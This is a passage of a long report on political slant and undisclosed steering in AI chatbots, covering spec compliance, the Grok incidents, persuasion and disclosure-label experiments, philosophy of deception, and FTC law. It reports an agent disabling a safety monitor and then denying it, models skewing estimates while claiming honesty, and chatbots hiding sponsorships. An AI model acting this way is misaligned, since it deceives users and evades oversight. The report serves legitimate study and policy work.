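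The overall figures are weak evidence about objectivity in particular. They rest on an average of fewer than three conversations per requirement, and a rule about haiku counts as much as fairness about abortion. Guo and Wolfe caution that they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often similar ones occur. They also used simple, everyday requests and didn't try to trick the models, so persistent users might see more failures.

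An outside audit of 16 models from six developers reached a broadly similar conclusion. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested the models against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines. They used each developer's models as judges, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge. They still found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

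OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. It explains that it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models can do, so some failures occur because training hasn't caught up with the rules. Others occur because a model learned to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behaved differently in a new situation. Honesty is one of the five values in the October Spec, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that only a week earlier the company had reported dishonesty by one of its own agents, which took out a safety monitor and later denied it.

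### Grok in 2025

The clearest public examples of a model departing from its developer's stated aims came from Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its internal policies and core values, but did not name the person responsible.

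xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. Even if both explanations are true, a single person had twice been able to alter Grok's political answers for everyone without a colleague's approval.

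In early July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours. They included telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. The result could have happened without anyone intending it, because xAI had told Grok to sound engaging and blunt, and doing so in a thread full of extremists conflicted with seeking the truth.

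xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

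xAI's explanation was that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had built it, Grok then looked for what the company or Musk had said, so that its answer would match theirs. This is plausible and fits what Willison saw. If it is right, the behaviour wasn't steering, because nobody chose it, but a user who asked for Grok's view would have received something close to Musk's.

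Publishing the prompt let outsiders check that it contained no instruction to consult Musk, but the prompt could not show what Grok had learned about its owner in training. xAI responded by adding the instruction to rely on independent analysis. That may stop Grok from searching for Musk's posts, but if training has already taught it to favour his opinions, Grok could give the same answer without a search.

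## Do slanted answers change people's views, and does disclosure help?

If a chatbot gives Elon Musk's opinion when a user asks for its own, the consequences depend partly on whether users change their minds after reading it. Researchers have run many experiments on this question, but most tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade. There is little evidence about ordinary chatbots, which may lean one way on a question such as whether the minimum wage should rise but have not been told to win an argument.

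### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model was arguing for. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

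Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person, which many people fear, added less than one point to their effect. Telling them to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 drafts. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's help.

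The more persuasive chatbots were usually less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

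The false claims don't seem to have changed people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they have to produce many claims and run out of good ones. Training on persuasive conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate, though it didn't make the models significantly more persuasive.

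Views about presidential candidates were harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots influenced the candidate's opponents more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

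These effects are fairly large for politics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it. Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all of them were told to stick to the facts.

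But these conversations were unlike everyday use. The participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked people whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 and then had a chatbot argue for the opposite view. Few people would seek out such a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would have a long political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey. The results are therefore a better guide to what a campaign could achieve with a willing audience than to how the slant in a model's ordinary answers affects people.

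### Chatbots with a hidden or ordinary slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to everyday use by having 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with GPT-3.5. Hidden text before each message gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. The researchers didn't tell participants that a chatbot might be biased.

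In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most used it like a search engine, and 81 percent of first messages asked what the subject was. Their opinions still moved towards the chatbot's slant. On subjects that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as those who used the neutral one.

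In another task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and then revised it. The largest changes came when the chatbot's slant was opposite to the participant's politics:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
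| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |

Each figure is the average change in that service's share of the budget. The changes clearly differed from those made with the neutral chatbot only in education for both groups, veterans for Democrats and public safety for Republicans.

The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the budget differently, so part of the slant was covert. The conservative chatbot referred to citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one to a more equitable society.

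This experiment is more like a business secretly slanting its chatbot, as a restaurant owners' association might, than like a developer's default model. Fisher and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76 percent of the statements, compared with 6 percent for the conservative chatbot and none for the liberal one. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

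The neutral chatbot's results may indicate how ordinary use affects people's views. On subjects that liberals tend to support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. GPT-3.5's usual liberal lean could explain this. But one subject was the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, which people may simply like once they know what it does. A comparison group that read a plain encyclopedia article would have helped separate these explanations.

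*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined the effect of models' own leanings more directly. While Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee for the 2024 election, American voters had five exchanges about politics with language models whose answers tended to favour him. Among voters who had been neutral, the shift in opinion correlated with how much the answers leaned towards Biden. This doesn't prove that the lean caused the shift, because a voter who was already warming to Biden might have asked questions that led to more favourable answers.

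A model's ordinary slant probably has less effect per conversation than deliberate persuasion, because the model isn't collecting evidence for one side. But it can reach people who never chose to hear a political argument. A user who asks what a $25 minimum wage would mean for a small café may get a slanted answer without thinking of the question as political. These experiments don't show the cumulative effect of such answers over months of use.

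### Do people expect chatbots to be neutral?

A hidden slant may do more harm if users assume there isn't one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked Americans to place ChatGPT on a scale from strong left-wing bias to strong right-wing bias. Most people who had been told nothing about its politics had no strong opinion on the matter. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party.

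People may notice more slant when they are asked to look for it than when they are, say, getting help with a budget. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, members of both parties thought that most models leaned left, but they were reading the answers to judge their slant.

Surveys about trust in AI don't establish how many users think chatbots are neutral. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which the National Consumer Law Center (2026) cites, 76 percent of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21 percent said they could trust it most or almost all of the time. Someone who distrusts chatbots because they invent sources may still think they are politically neutral. People can also rely on an AI's answer after telling a pollster that they don't trust AI.

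### Do people accept answers without checking them?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued the July 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accept AI answers without fact-checking them. The National Consumer Law Center, which wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, traced the citation to a *Forbes* column about a study by Anthropic. The column's headline said that 91 percent of users don't fact-check AI.

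That study, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), covered 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, held on Claude's website during one week in January 2026. It used a Claude model to look for signs of 11 good habits, including checking facts, in each conversation. The 91 percent is the share of conversations in which the model found no sign of the user checking facts, not a share of users or of answers that users accepted.

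If a user asked Claude for the federal minimum wage and then confirmed the answer on a government website, the study would count the conversation as one without fact-checking, because the check happened outside the chat. It would also miss a user who compared the answer with what they already knew, or who disregarded it. Some conversations may have contained little to check, such as those about the wording of a wedding speech. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not observe another 13 habits, which take place outside the chat, and that its sample probably contained many early adopters.

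Anthropic later interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI, and published the results in September 2026 as *How people check Claude's work*. Of those interviewed, 51 percent described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a colleague or another AI model. This result can't replace the 91 percent figure, because the interviewees were volunteers and most were experienced users. But it confirms that people check in ways the earlier study couldn't detect.

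Interviewees most often named a lack of expertise as the obstacle to checking. This is a particular problem with slanted answers, because a user who has never heard of Neumark's research can't notice that an answer leaves it out, even after checking every sentence. So even a reliable figure for how often people check facts would not measure how often they detect bias.

### Labels that say an AI wrote the answer

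Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. This disclosure might make people more careful, but it doesn't show which way an answer is slanted.

Earlier research on AI labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. However, people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by 9.74 points on average. It made no significant difference whether people thought the author was an AI model or a human expert, or saw no label.

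Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a GPT-5.6 chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy using facts and evidence and to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in a group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent label before and during the chat saying that the content was AI-generated. The researchers could rule out anything larger than a small effect of the label in either direction.

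The label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. In every group, at least 98 percent knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A label might be more useful on social media posts, because readers often can't tell who or what wrote them.

### Warnings about aims and slant

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which revealed the position it would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its aim. Support rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. These participants also argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and were more willing to penalise the campaign behind the chatbot, though they weren't significantly angrier.

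The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its aim might put people on guard more than learning its position would. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a real user who saw the notice might leave at once. Still, the disclosure gives people information that the ordinary label lacks, and the result fits the FTC's emphasis on telling users what a system is meant to do.

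DiGiuseppe and Robison tested warnings about which way a chatbot is slanted. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources. A stronger warning also suggested that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported that party, and showed a photo of him with one of its politicians.

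Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when participants saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than a general statement that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot rather than ignored it.

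If the economists are right, the resistance left people less well informed in this case. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of participants abandoned the mistaken belief entirely, but only 22.1 percent did so after the stronger warning. The warnings also didn't need to be accurate to have an effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT's data favoured Republican sources and told Republicans the opposite, and found no significant difference in the effect. A politician could therefore use a false warning to make supporters less likely to accept accurate information.

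A good disclosure would help users discount a slant without making them reject sound evidence. For example, a user who learns that a chatbot gives little space to research on job losses might look that research up. Neither of these experiments tested a notice like this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr described a campaign's instructions, and DiGiuseppe and Robison made claims about bias before a conversation in which the chatbot was correcting errors. It is still unknown whether an accurate notice about a model's usual slant would improve people's judgment.

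People who notice a slant for themselves may not get the same protection. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of participants who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Or a warning may work better because it comes before the conversation, while some people may recognise a slant only after it has affected them.

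General knowledge of AI might help a little. Among Democrats discussing subjects that conservatives tend to support, those who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the chatbot's slant. But the evidence for other groups and tasks was weak or absent, and people who say they know about AI may differ in other ways, so these results are not enough to show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

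Disclosure may also change which chatbot people use. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If people used slant labels this way, they would know more about their chatbot's politics but might hear less from the other side.

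## When does deliberate steering deceive users?

People can choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot only if someone tells them which is which. A developer that doesn't disclose its chatbot's leaning may be deceiving users, or may only be leaving them uninformed. Philosophers have written a lot about this difference, mostly in human speakers.

### Lying, deceiving and misleading

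In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mahon surveys definitions of both terms. Traditionally, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner lied without deceiving the guards about where the man was.

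On the traditional definition, you deceive someone when you intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or think is false. This doesn't require a lie, or even words. A footballer's feint deceives an opponent, to adapt an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). True statements can deceive too. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary, who went out with Valentino the night before, truthfully answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter.

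Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them. Suppose you hide part of a newspaper so that a friend won't learn about a distant earthquake. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call this deception because it prevents a true belief. Critics reply that your friend is only uninformed and doesn't falsely believe there was no earthquake. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes a middle position. He holds that withholding information is deception when it leads someone to draw a false conclusion. This rule is useful for chatbots because every answer leaves something out.

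They also disagree about intention. Chisholm and Feehan think people can deceive by accident, but many others call that misleading and reserve "deceiving" for deliberate cases. But the deceiver doesn't always have to know the truth. Someone who convinces a friend that a bridge is safe, with no idea whether it is, arguably deceives the friend if the bridge is dangerous. Similarly, a developer that had never looked at the research could deceive users by training a chatbot to assure them that a higher minimum wage doesn't eliminate any jobs.

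### The developer and the model

It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) therefore leaves intention out of its definition of deception, as researchers who study deception in animals do. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

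How the model came to make the statement still matters. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes between a model that repeats a misconception because training made those words likely and one that favours a falsehood because it misleads people. For example, one chatbot might misstate the effects of the minimum wage because the error is common on the web. Another, rewarded for collecting petition signatures, might learn to make the same error because it brings in more signatures. Evans and colleagues warn that this kind of training could produce falsehoods without the developer knowing.

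A model's state of mind matters less when people steer it deliberately, because they have intentions of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can lie through a machine, for instance by entering false answers at a cash machine. Evans and colleagues compare an AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied, even though she hasn't. Similarly, a developer could train a model to "believe" a falsehood, so that users were deceived even though the model was honest. This is one reason Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which compares statements with the world, as well as honesty, which compares them with the system's beliefs.

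They would hold the developer or whoever instructs the system responsible, depending on who caused the falsehood. If a restaurant owners' association secretly told a chatbot to mislead visitors about the minimum wage, the association would be the main deceiver. If the chatbot had good reason to trust a source that turned out to be wrong, probably nobody deserves a penalty.

Users can form false beliefs about a subject, such as the minimum wage, or about the chatbot itself. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, draws a related distinction between statements *by* an AI model and statements *about* it. A developer that advertises a neutral chatbot but trains it to oppose wage increases has misdescribed its product, even if every sentence the chatbot writes is true. A chatbot can also misstate the federal minimum wage even though its developer has described the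 product accurately, including its tendency to make mistakes.

### Five versions of the minimum-wage answer

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs and whether it should rise. A developer could steer the answer in at least five ways:

| What the developer does | False belief about the minimum wage? | False belief about the chatbot? | Does it deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a default of presenting both sides | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
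| Uses the same default without publishing it | Unlikely | Unlikely | Not by itself |
| Selects true findings that favour one side | Likely | Likely | Yes, unless the user knows the answer is one-sided |
| Alters a finding for a good cause | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Tilts the answer for a sponsor | Possible | Likely | Yes, unless the user knows about the sponsor |

Most users will never read the published default, but this hardly matters because anyone can see that the answer presents two sides. The answer would mislead people only if it made lopsided evidence about jobs look balanced.

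If the developer doesn't publish the default, users may not realise that anyone chose it, but they haven't necessarily drawn a false conclusion. Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition might count the secrecy as deception, but then a restaurant that kept a recipe secret would be deceiving its customers too. The developer does deceive users if it claims that nobody has shaped the answers, or trains the chatbot to deny that it has instructions.

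In the third version, the developer wants users to oppose an increase, so the chatbot describes Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's findings and never mentions Dube's. Every sentence is accurate, but a user who asked what the research shows will conclude that it mostly shows job losses. This is because, as the philosopher Paul Grice explained, listeners in ordinary conversation assume that a cooperative speaker is giving them as much information as they need. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that this applies especially to AI models, because calling a chatbot an "assistant" implies that it is cooperating with the user. The answer is therefore a palter. The same selection would be fine in a speech the user requested for a restaurant owners' association. If Dube's work were missing only because a web search had failed to find it, the answer would be misleading, but most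 philosophers wouldn't call it deceptive.

In the fourth version, the developer wants to build support for a raise, so it has the chatbot say that job losses offset 3 percent of low-wage workers' gains, when the median published estimate is 13 percent. The developer is lying through the chatbot. The good cause may affect how wrong the lie is, but the traditional definition of lying includes white lies.

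Models sometimes skew factual answers to help a good cause without anyone telling them to. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user had made a bet. In some prompts, an estimate above a certain number would send a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. In others, the rule was reversed. A model that ignored the bet would help the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

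Gemini often wrote in its reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, that it was taking the donation into account. Claude models more often wrote that they were ignoring it. In one example, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. It started at 54 million and revised down to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was being honest. The bet is artificial, and Betley and colleagues caution against using their results to rank models, partly because they developed the tests mainly on Claude. Nothing suggests that any developer intended this behaviour, so on most accounts no person deceived the user. But the user still gets a skewed number and an assurance that it is accurate, as they would if someone had planned it.

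In the fifth version, the restaurant owners' association pays the developer to have the chatbot emphasise job losses. The chatbot's claims about jobs may all be true, but the user will probably misunderstand why it emphasises them. When OpenAI (2026) began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence the answers, which would remain "independent and unbiased". A company that made this promise and then sold the emphasis of its answers would deceive users even if every claim about jobs were true. Without such a promise, deception depends on whether users reasonably assume that the answer is independent. US regulators have long treated advertising that passes for impartial advice as deceptive, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026).

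### Is a developer like an editor?

Defenders of steering point out that developers can't avoid it. ZwillGen argues that no unshaped model exists, and notes that a developer must decide how confident a model should be before it answers instead of admitting uncertainty. Users want both answers and accuracy, but more of one often means less of the other. A developer must also decide how firmly a model should resist a user's bias. A model that disagrees with users isn't telling them what they want to hear, but it may be protecting them from a mistake. If steering were deceptive in itself, any choice a developer made on these questions would be deceptive.

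Editors also make such choices. A newspaper editor decides which minimum-wage study deserves an article, and Wikipedia's editors decide how much space to give it. People don't usually think these choices alone deceive them. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) compares AI developers to search engines, which also decide which results are relevant and which come first. An American court has described search results as opinions about how significant websites are. ICLE adds that users can compare chatbots and switch, and that public criticism led Google to revise Gemini's image generator quickly. If developers declare their aims, someone who dislikes Claude's reticence about politics can use Grok instead. An openly conservative or progressive chatbot would then be no more deceptive than an openly partisan newspaper.

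Critics reply that declared aims don't help people who never see them. Evans and colleagues observe that almost all customers ignore companies' long terms of service, and a long specification for a chatbot is unlikely to attract many more readers. A newspaper also gives its readers clues that a chatbot doesn't, through its name, its reputation and, usually, the labels on its opinion pages. A chatbot can use the same neutral voice to summarise research and to promote a policy.

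A single chatbot can also reach as many people as a large number of newspapers, and it can tell each of them something different. Evans and colleagues warn that an AI system could mislead the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth. For example, it could give a careful summary to an economist who asked about the minimum wage and a distorted one to a teenager looking for a first job. Because the economist would never see the distorted summary, they would have no chance to expose the error.

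Slant can also be impossible to see in any one answer. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The researchers found this by comparing many answers, but even they could not tell whether any particular answer was biased, and a real investor would have only one.

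Defenders can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that one article rarely reveals a newspaper's slant either, and that critics discover it by reading hundreds. Chatbots are in some ways easier to study, because a researcher can ask one the same question a thousand times but can't rerun an editor's choice of front page. Journalists and competitors can also read the specifications and warn everyone else.

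Users could also check for themselves by asking a chatbot, as Evans and colleagues suggest, whether they would significantly change their minds if they researched the topic independently for a day. A truthful system that had left out Dube's findings would have to say yes. But the method depends on the system being truthful about its omissions. The giraffe experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because models claimed to be unbiased while adjusting their estimates.

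The comparison with editors shows that developers may exercise judgment, but not that they may hide it. Readers accept an editor's choices partly because they know someone is making them and because they can look elsewhere if they dislike the results. Developers can claim the same acceptance only if users have some idea of what the chatbot favours and outsiders can test it.

### Four tests for legitimate steering

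*Model vs. User* (2026), a study of methods for steering models' values, treats both sides of each value trade-off as legitimate, but warns that developers could use the methods to nudge people without their knowledge and encourages them to be open about using them. This seems right, because how honest the steering is doesn't depend on which legitimate value it favours. But a truthful description of the developer's aims isn't enough. If a developer states deep in a long specification that its chatbot understates job losses, nearly every user is still deceived. To avoid deceiving them, developers would have to tell users in a form they are likely to notice. Even then, the altered figure wouldn't be acceptable advice, because users who noticed the warning still wouldn't know the real figure.

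Another test is whether the developer distorts the facts. Evans and colleagues propose a version in which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This version doesn't require proof of what the developer intended. They give the minimum wage as one example of a question on which informed people reasonably disagree. A chatbot that said flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment could fail the test. It would pass if it said that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, but that many people read the evidence differently.

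This test catches the altered figure but misses the palter and probably the sponsored answer. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had users ask to book a particular flight through a chatbot whose instructions favoured other airlines. The models rarely lied when they suggested a sponsored flight instead. But Grok 4.1 described the sponsored flight in disproportionately flattering terms 96 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time. Some models also left out prices that would have made the sponsored flight look bad. Evans and colleagues recognise this gap. They also want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but think that standard is too vague to enforce at first.

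A third test is whether users can change the steering, and sometimes they can. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiments with other models, which had to choose between a sponsored flight and one at about half the price. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0 percent.

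But users can correct steering only if they know about it. In another of Maier and colleagues' experiments, models instructed to promote payday lenders recommended them to a user in financial distress in about 96 percent of trials. Someone who urgently needs money may not think to ask for a neutral comparison. The test can also be too strict, because a chatbot that openly refuses to help build a bomb deceives nobody, even though users can't switch the refusal off.

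The last test is whether users would object if someone told them about the steering. This test comes closest to identifying what is wrong with deception, which is that deception usually works only while the other person doesn't know about it. Most people would probably object to the altered figure and the secret sponsor, and few would mind a default of presenting both sides.

It is difficult to decide what counts as an objection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. Fewer than a quarter of this chatbot's users noticed any bias. Participants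 could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, and most people who had kept theirs still did.

A person can be happy with a book and still resent how a chatbot sold it, so keeping the book doesn't show that this secret promotion passes the test. Salvi and colleagues measured whether people valued the book, but didn't measure whether they would have agreed to the method beforehand. Preferences about the answers themselves are no better a guide, since people may prefer an undisclosed advertisement precisely because they don't know it is one. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users often failed to recognise advertisements in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose them.

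People can also object to steering that makes answers more accurate. Someone who is sure that minimum wages never reduce employment might be annoyed to learn that a developer had trained its chatbot to mention the contrary evidence. A better version of the test is therefore whether users would object to the developer's *aim* as a reason for the answer, not whether they like the answer. A user can dislike the aim of reporting all the evidence without having been misled, but most users would want to know if the developer aimed to please a sponsor, so that they could discount the answer.

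None of these tests is enough alone, but two of them cover most of each other's gaps. A developer could apply both by refusing to alter facts for any cause and disclosing every aim that users would want to consider when deciding how far to trust an answer. A published page would be enough to disclose a default of presenting both sides, but a sponsor would need to be disclosed in a notice beside the answer. Such a notice can remove the deception, although the evidence on labels suggests that many people would still follow the sponsored advice.

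A developer's responsibility can also change when it learns of a slant. If a chatbot picks up a slant from its training data and nobody knows, its answers may mislead people, but on most accounts the developer hasn't deceived them. Suppose researchers then show the developer that the chatbot regularly leaves out one side's evidence on the minimum wage. If the developer does nothing and continues to advertise the chatbot as neutral, it is now deceiving users, even though the slant was accidental, because it knowingly lets them keep a false belief that its advertising encourages.

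## How does the law treat undisclosed steering?

In the United States, a developer can break consumer law without meaning to deceive anyone. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983, whether a practice is deceptive depends on its likely effect on customers, not on the company's intent. This meaning is broader than the one used by philosophers who reserve the word "deceiving" for deliberate cases.

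The FTC's test for deception has three parts. A company must have made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that is likely to mislead people. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading element must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as neutral on political questions but has trained it to argue against minimum-wage increases. The FTC would have a fairly good case, because the advertisement is false, a reasonable customer could believe it, and some customers would have picked a different chatbot if they had known.

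The case is harder if the developer never used the word "neutral". The FTC can act against implied claims, but when an advertisement's meaning isn't clear on its face, the 1983 policy requires outside evidence of how customers understand it, such as a survey. The FTC also generally ignores puffery (exaggerated praise that ordinary people don't take literally). Its recent AI cases have been more straightforward. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) cites actions against companies such as DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, gives replacing a lawyer and detecting weapons as examples of claims that the FTC can test.

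### The proposal of July 2026

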